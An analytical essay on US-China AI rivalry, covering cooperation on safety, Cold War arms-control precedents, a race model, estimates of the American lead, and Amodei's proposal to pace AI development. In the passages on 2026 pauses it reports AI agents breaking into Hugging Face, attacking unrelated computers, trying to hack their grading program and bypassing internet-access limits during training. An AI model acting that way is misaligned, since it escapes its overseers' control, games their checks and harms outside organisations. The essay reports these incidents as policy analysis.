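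From the Chinese side, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao notes that Trump and Xi's May 2026 agreement to start an official dialogue on AI came after two years without one.

Diplomats have reason to doubt that talks between the United States and China can be kept apart from the rest of the relationship. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a former American diplomat recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Even easy agreements take time. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, it took more than a year of negotiation before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep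 control over the use of nuclear weapons, although hardly anyone wants to hand them over to AI.

It is also unclear how much the two countries' fears overlap. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found experts in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control. But they searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common the worry is. Chan thinks American safety experts too often assume that China shares their fears. He says Chinese companies have less computing power and expect self-improving AI to be a long way off, while officials worry more about social unrest and threats to the Communist Party.

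Chan does see growing Chinese concern about cyberattacks, especially since Anthropic announced Mythos. That concern fits Zhang and Du's proposal better than it fits a treaty on superintelligence.

### Where rivals can work together on technical safety

A supporter of chip controls may like the idea of cooperation but worry that China will learn something useful from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines that worry. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the study in April 2025. Its 22 authors include Bengio; staff of the Safe AI Forum, which helps run IDAIS; and researchers at RAND, which has long advised the American military. They are a small example of people from cosmopolitan and national security institutions working together.

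For each area of research, they asked whether cooperation could:

- advance the most capable AI in the world, including its harmful abilities;
- help a rival catch up or get ahead;
- reveal other sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid;
- give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these criteria to four areas and rated each risk as minimal, moderate or in between:

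| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival | Reveals secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems and chips) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (shared standards and procedures) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
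| Evaluations (testing what AI systems can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. They consider infrastructure and evaluations harder but don't rule out either. Checking a claim about a system usually reveals less than investigating the system from scratch. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory using only sensors with an agreed resolution. If rivals build a verification tool together, one of them might hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

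Evaluations are a difficult case because a good test of a dangerous ability can help someone develop it. Testers look for ways to get a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own model. A test also gives anyone trying to build a cyberweapon a score to aim for. Yet this is where a cosmopolitan might want cooperation most. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an argument that sharing ways to test models for the ability to create new pathogens or escape human control is "delicate but doable" and would be among the most valuable results of talks with China. By that argument's rule of thumb, America should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

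The rule is a fair way to find out why an expert wants a lead. Someone who wants it for the sake of safety should usually accept the exchange, since a Chinese accident could harm people everywhere, but someone who wants the largest possible lead might object to giving China the 2%.

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and none of them lists a Chinese institution. The study also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so a government can't use it to decide whether a moderate risk is worth taking. Still, it gives some support to Zhang and Du. A common definition of an AI incident, with rules about when to report one, falls under protocols, the area rated safest. Two governments could agree to report a runaway cyberattack without showing each other how they test for one.

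### From the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to the ABM Treaty

Supporters of cooperation on AI often cite the Cold War as a precedent. In 2024 the IDAIS scientists credited scientific and governmental coordination with helping prevent a thermonuclear catastrophe. The experts behind that coordination also had different loyalties.

On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories said they spoke as human beings, not as members of any nation or creed. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asked readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest." They wanted governments to give up war altogether, and thought an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would help but not be enough. But they also appealed to governments' self-interest, urging them to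 admit that a world war could not serve their own purposes.

The manifesto also called for scientists to meet. Twenty-two of them gathered in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. They came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and took part as individuals. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, spent many years organising the conferences that followed. Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend and couldn't speak freely, but several were senior enough to take ideas back to people in power.

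Meanwhile, economists, physicists and political scientists at RAND, Harvard and MIT were working out how to make America safer in a world with two nuclear powers. Thomas Schelling, an economist, explained part of the problem with a story about an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for.

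Their reasoning led to the strange conclusion that two rival countries were safer if neither defended its cities against missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim could still retaliate with 100, which is enough to deter the attack. If one country then built a defence that could shoot down 100 missiles, the defence would be nearly useless against a first strike by all 1,000, but it could stop the weakened retaliation. The other country would therefore see it as preparation for an attack and build more missiles.

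Adler says these American experts played a key role in creating the shared understanding behind arms control. Leaders had never experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so they depended on theories about how one might start. American officials took up the experts' ideas in the 1960s. Jerome Wiesner, for instance, attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

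The ideas then had to reach the Soviet Union, and Adler uses the case to study how ideas spread from one nation's experts to another's. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on why missile defences would speed up the arms race. Many Soviet participants found this hard to accept, because defending one's people seemed obviously right. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reacted the same way when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the argument to him in 1967. A smaller group of American and Soviet scientists kept discussing it, and official negotiations began in 1969.

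In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Each side would check the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors.

The cosmopolitan scientists contributed urgency and, through Pugwash, a place where Americans and Soviets could talk. The strategists contributed the theory and had better access to American officials. The theory probably reached Moscow sooner because of Pugwash, and it gave the scientists much more to offer a president who wasn't going to abolish his arsenal.

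They also clashed, since many who wanted disarmament thought that arms control made an intolerable situation respectable. The ABM Treaty deliberately left millions of civilians exposed to attack, which is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's appeal to humanity. The strategists replied that disarmament could be more dangerous than deterrence, because a country that hid a few bombs could then threaten all the others. Some even wanted more weapons, provided they could survive a surprise attack and so remove the temptation to shoot first.

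The strategists disagreed among themselves too. Donald Brennan edited a leading book on arms control and national security in 1961, but by the end of the decade he supported missile defence. He popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the theory behind the treaty. He and his opponents all wanted to protect Americans but disagreed about how.

The factions Adler found in the arms control community are an encouraging precedent for AI safety experts, because they suggest that a community can change policy without settling what it ultimately stands for. But it's hard to say how much the experts' ideas mattered compared with other pressures. Missile defence was expensive and didn't work very well, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that America would build a better system. They might have signed the ABM Treaty without being convinced by the theory.

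The treaty's end fits Rawls's description of a modus vivendi. The United States withdrew in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, saying it needed protection from missiles from smaller hostile states. By then it was so much stronger than Russia that withdrawing seemed to carry little risk.

### A balance of forces and a lead

The arms controllers asked each superpower to accept that the other could destroy it, whereas supporters of a democratic lead want democracies to have an advantage that China can't match. This is the most serious problem with the analogy, because the ABM Treaty banned a kind of advantage that AI might provide. A superintelligence that could find submarines and shoot down missiles would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, as the arms controllers feared missile defence would.

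Nuclear history suggests that rivals resist agreements that would preserve the other side's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The ABM Treaty fits the pattern, since talks began around the time the Soviet Union caught up with America in land-based long-range missiles.

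Supporters of an American lead can reasonably reply that accepting a balance didn't stop the superpowers from competing. After 1972 both put several warheads on each missile, and America kept trying to build better submarines and more accurate weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty even preserved the lead of five nuclear powers over everyone else. An AI agreement could likewise ban the most dangerous projects while letting America stay ahead in chips, medicine and ordinary software.

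That reply works for people who want a lead to make American companies more careful or keep America prosperous, but not for those who want lasting military superiority, which China could hardly accept. Amodei has asked for superiority and, more recently, global coordination.

AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that America can delay China's most powerful AI but not prevent it. If that is right, the choice may not last, and supporters of an American lead would have to plan for some kind of balance, as the arms controllers did. But they might reasonably want to negotiate while America is ahead and has more to offer.

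AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons. Hatz lists common objections to the nuclear comparison, including that AI has civilian uses throughout the economy, it is difficult to detect, and private companies do much of the work. She adds that experts disagree about the risks. The arms controllers argued about how a nuclear war might begin, but Hiroshima had already shown what the bomb could do to a city. An AI safety community that includes people with different loyalties will also have to persuade governments that the danger is real.

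## Does a lead buy time for safety or make the race more dangerous?

Amodei expects a lead over China to give American developers time to be careful, while Tegmark expects trying to win to make both countries careless. If evidence showed that Amodei was wrong about the effect of a lead, he could stop supporting chip controls without caring any less about democracy or humanity.

Both views could be partly right. A lead may leave time for precautions even though pursuing it makes the other side more desperate. A mathematical model from 2013 shows when each effect is stronger.

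### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for all the teams.

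A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If the rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team finds the rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*, the leader's safety level will be *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

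To see why, suppose the leader has chosen a safety level of *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by taking fewer precautions, which means cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. That is also its chance of success, and so its expected payoff. If it stays behind instead, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI succeeds, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking is better if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*)

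which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. If the leader is more careful than that, the runner-up cuts its precautions to get in front, and the leader cuts its own to get back in front. They continue until the leader's safety has fallen to *D*/*e*, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking.

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the runner-up would overtake a leader whose safety level is 0.5, because it could expect almost 0.3 from overtaking and 0.25 from staying behind. At a safety level of 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2, so the teams stop cutting safety.

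| | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Longer lead, more enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Chip controls that only lengthened the lead would make a disaster less likely, but if they also doubled China's enmity, a disaster would be more likely than it was before the controls. A longer lead reduces the risk only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. In this example, lengthening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the risk as long as enmity stays below 0.75.

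### The lead and the rival's fear

Supporters of a democratic lead try to increase *D*, while Tegmark, Robinson and Werner worry more about enmity, *e*. Werner argues that if Chinese leaders believed the claim that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subjugated, they would logically try to catch up or to stop everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues thought that building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims could reduce enmity.

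They gave both teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the runner-up's. So while America leads, its developers' caution depends on how much China fears an American victory, not on how much America fears a Chinese one. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI should reduce China's fear, but his wish for democracies to be militarily superior should increase it.

The model can also be used to check a rule Amodei proposed in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes it, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. The formula gives the same rule when enmity is 1. The leader's safety then equals its lead, and it has to assume that its rival would take no precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could safely be twice as careful, because the runner-up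 would also fear a disaster and hold back. Amodei's rule is therefore right if China thinks an American superintelligence would be as bad as a catastrophe, but too strict if China is less hostile.

Enmity could even exceed 1, though Armstrong and colleagues left out such cases. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about AI might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

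Loyalties can therefore affect the danger as well as experts' opinions about it. If both teams only wanted somebody to build safe AI, enmity would be 0 and the leader could take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues summarize this as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". But concern for everyone doesn't guarantee low enmity, because someone who believes that the rival's victory would enslave humanity may dread it more than a nationalist does.

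Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and America has several leading companies. Applying the formula to each rival separately, again with invented numbers, shows how this affects the value of a lead over China. Suppose an American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company whose enmity is 0.1, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese company whose enmity is 1. The American rival would limit the leader's safety level to 0.5, but the Chinese rival would limit it to 0.3, even though it is further behind. If the American rival's enmity were 0.5, it would limit the leader's safety level to 0.1, and a longer lead over China would not raise that limit.

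### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams may be unsure of their capabilities and of a system's safety, may dislike some rivals more than others, and may adjust to one another over time. Their analysis also leaves out other factors that matter more to the dispute over China.

The runner-up in the model can only cut its precautions, but a real government could also attack, as Hendrycks, Katzke and Futerman all warn. Bauschard thinks that if the American lead were very large, China might decide that its chance to act was running out.

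Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that China would attack. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power is unlikely to go to war with another over what looks like harmless computer research. But Rendall and colleagues think China or America might risk war if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. So a lead could become more dangerous just when its supporters expected to benefit from it.

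The model also excludes everyone outside the two teams, so what happens to people in Kenya, for example, doesn't affect the score. A dictatorship that controls its AI perfectly counts as a success for its own team.

The leader also can't help its rival to be safer, though in reality it could publish a method for controlling AI that barely reduces its capability. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted the other's bombs to go off by accident.

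Finally, the leader in the model takes as many precautions as competition from its rival allows, but a real company might use the time its lead provides to make more money or get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues make a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that the American government would care enough about safety to give up part of its lead. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

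### How long the lead is

The model measures a lead by dividing it by the time needed to take every precaution. A six-month lead is worth 0.25 if the precautions would take two years, while even a two-year lead is worth only 0.2 if they would take ten. The same lead is therefore worth much more on Amodei's view than on Tegmark's, because Amodei is more hopeful about safety research.

Most recent estimates of the lead compare closed models, which developers run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American, and China makes many of the best open-weight ones, so the gap gives a rough idea of the lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch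 AI's *Open-weight models* give figures for hacking ability.

| Ability and period | Source | Open-weight models' delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 estimate | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General ability, 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 estimate | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

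These figures show no clear trend, since the gap in general ability grew slightly while AISI's figure for the gap in hacking shrank. All of them fall well short of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes democracies can secure by 2028. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, gives an overall gap of four to eight months, which is similar to these figures.

The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It suggests public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap it shows could really be nearly eight months. But testers sometimes pay outside companies to run open models, and if those companies run them badly, the gap looks larger than it is.

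Companies can also keep their best models private, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Chinese companies may do the same, and a comparison with open-weight models would leave out those private models.

The size of the lead also depends on the task. The Decoder reports that when British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading American models, it was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but trailed the American models by a wide margin. Bauschard points out that China could be behind in the most advanced models and still ahead in robots or factories. For safety, the most important lead is in the abilities that could make AI uncontrollable, and nobody knows exactly which those are.

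A lead of a few months also may not give America lasting control over the technology. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American companies reached superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely. Unless the first superintelligence gave its owner an immediate, decisive advantage, America might soon lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

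Publishing estimates of the lead could make a race more dangerous. Suppose the two teams in the race model have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows both capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%, because teams that find they are closely matched cut most of their precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build. An AI treaty might avoid part of the problem by having inspectors report on each side's precautions but keep what they learn about its capabilities confidential.

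### How companies have used their lead

Anthropic's rules give the clearest example of caution that depends on a lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

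This supports the claim that close competition makes developers less careful, and the claim is stronger because Anthropic weakened a promise about its own conduct. But the competitor could just as easily be OpenAI as a Chinese company. A policy that pauses development only when Anthropic has a significant lead gives little protection when several companies are close together. The policy also doesn't show that Anthropic would pause if it had a longer lead.

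Companies did pause later that year, but more because of accidents than because of a comfortable lead. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

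In September OpenAI announced a wider pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an agent bypassing limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

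The pauses didn't require a lead of 12 to 24 months. A two-week pause uses up less than an eighth of a four-month lead. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The pauses show that a frightening incident can slow a company with close rivals, but not that the company would stop for the years Tegmark thinks may be necessary. A supporter of a democratic lead could also argue that OpenAI might not have stopped if a Chinese company had been only two weeks behind.

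Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview may be the best example of a developer using its lead for safety. It came before any such accident was known and gave software makers time to fix their products. But the limits applied to the model's release, and Anthropic could keep developing more powerful models.

Once an open-weight model has similar abilities, attackers can download it, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. Software makers therefore have only a few months to make repairs, and Amodei is right that a longer lead would give them more time. But finding a method for controlling superintelligence may take much more than a few months, and nobody can tell in advance how long.

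### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Whether China is trying to win matters because America could be far more careful if Chinese leaders didn't mind much who built superintelligence first. In the race model, the leader could take every precaution with a lead of 0.2 and a Chinese enmity of 0.2 or less.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that China isn't racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent. China's top leaders hadn't made it a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.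 The two researchers think the real race is between American companies.

Transformer gives more recent evidence for this. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Chinese AI companies also attract much less investment. Zhipu, one of the leading ones, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

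In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues also concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and said China wasn't obviously speaking or acting in public as if it wanted to get there first. American policy hasn't been consistent. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

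These sources are less independent than they look. The Transformer article's writer co-wrote a paper on the race with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. The qualification "in public" also matters, because a government could hide an early research project more easily than a huge data centre. But Transformer interviewed several specialists on China, and the plans it cites are public documents.

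The best contrary evidence comes from *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), which found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring other routes to AGI, including AI that learns through a body. If it is right, someone who looks only for giant data centres and language models could miss an important part of China's effort. CSET, which published the study, has also agreed with Eric Schmidt and the retired American general Jack Shanahan that China is ahead in putting AI to practical use, but said they had overlooked China's continued interest in AGI.

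ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* sets out the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points out that the Politburo called for the development of AGI in spring 2023. But the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so officials who use it may mean a tool for many industries. The sceptic adds that an earlier Chinese "AI megaproject" had only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

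Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and the other between the superpowers. China does compete with America in AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and some Chinese state institutes want to as well. But the public evidence doesn't show a Chinese national effort to build superintelligence before America does.

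Supporters of chip controls can claim some credit for this. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, selling them more chips might give them a reason to race.

Critics of the controls can't easily argue both that the controls provoke China to race and that China still isn't racing after four years of them. They can reply that Chinese leaders won't react strongly until they believe superintelligence is possible. American companies' recent progress has given those leaders more reason to believe it.

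## Can a country seek cooperation from a rival it is trying to outpace?

If China's leaders come to believe that superintelligence is possible, they might try harder to build it first, or they might agree to limits. American policy could affect which they choose. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) is a good test case because he wanted China to help slow AI down and America to get further ahead of China in the meantime.

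Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Two things persuaded Amodei that the industry needed it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

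In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk.

### Amodei's three steps

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
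2. AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they develop AI.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports in *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* that the evaluators would get desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic editing them. The company could remove material such as trade secrets, but not a conclusion just because it was embarrassing. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work.

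The second step needs the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. For the third, according to HK01, Amodei described four levels of cooperation, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons;
- common tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI;
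- a worldwide slowdown or pause.

He thinks the last is unlikely any time soon. The day after he published the essay, he told CBS that he didn't know whether a common speed limit was possible, because the military advantage of being ahead was so large, but that countries should try. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported the interview in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026).

Amodei compares the speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the superpowers capped their missiles without giving them up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

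Evaluators inside the data centre could tell the two apart, so Amodei's first step might eventually make his third possible. But China would have to let outsiders into its AI companies, and America probably would too. Neither government is likely to allow that while it suspects the other of using safety as an excuse to spy.

### A slowdown that keeps America ahead

Amodei doesn't want democracies to slow down so much that China overtakes them. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks policymakers to stop sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. He also wants companies to protect their models' weights from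 theft.

Anthropic's CEO thinks AI curbs on China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article relays reporting by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

The lead is partly a safeguard against cheating. *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, from Taiwan's UDN, summarises Amodei's warning against naivety. If democracies held back because they expected China to do the same, and China then broke its word, AI might make China dominant. A two-year lead would give America time to notice the cheating and respond, but a two-week lead might not.

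### Why China objects to the accusation of distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's outputs. A weaker model trained on a stronger one's answers gains some of its skill for much less money than training from scratch would take. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

The dispute is about copying a model's abilities without permission. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. Anthropic made a different accusation, that the Chinese company Moonshot had sent nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as its own. This would be deceptive even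 if Moonshot never trained a model on the answers.

China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, saying that many AI companies use distillation and that America wants a monopoly on the industry. China has also accused the United States of a double standard. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get the models' answers. Still, using someone's model without permission is mainly a commercial wrong. To treat it as a safety problem, Americans have to argue that a more capable Chinese AI industry is dangerous in itself, which no Chinese government will accept.

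In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei argues that distillation can't bring China level with America but can bring it within a few months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because Chinese companies also read published research, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets.

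If these rough estimates are right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that America could probably slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead. But this reasoning partly conflicts with Amodei's plan to stop distillation. Chinese companies that could no longer learn from American models would fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown would also slow them less.

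The American and Chinese governments may have one interest in common. Merchants on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, sell access to Claude through relay services that send users' questions abroad. According to NDTV, Chinese regulators are worried about data leaks, so they might restrict some of the same traffic as the Americans.

### Objections to pacing

President Trump rejects pacing but agrees with Amodei that America should stay ahead of China. He called the effort to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland. If he believes that, even a small risk of losing the lead will seem too great to take for the sake of safety.

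David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has a different objection. According to Guancha, he said OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous, and that trading some performance for reliability would be good business. The companies' pauses that summer suggest he is right about slowdowns of a few weeks. But over a year or two, a company that slowed down alone could lose its customers to one that didn't, which is why Amodei wants the companies to act together.

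Interviewed for Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says that even companies that want to slow down would first have to agree on what to limit, such as models' abilities or the computing power used to develop new ones. They would then need a way to check compliance, and the government would have to allow the agreement and stop anyone from defecting. His colleague Scott Singer adds that the science of verification is still at an early stage.

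None of these objections depends on wanting to contain China, and Leicht's would apply if China didn't exist.

### Objections to the demand for a lead

The Chinese reaction focused mostly on the lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. But according to UDN, it also described loss of control as a problem for all humanity and argued that shutting out Chinese companies would make such a loss more likely.

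Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, thought the essay showed both that AI was becoming riskier and that Amodei remained hostile to China (World Journal, *美大佬喊「AI煞車」 環時：新冷戰劇本 為遏制中國發展*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead.

State media give up nothing by agreeing that AI is risky, and no Chinese official in these reports offered to slow down. Singer says Beijing rejected the idea, but he thinks its reaction probably reflects the rivalry with America and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

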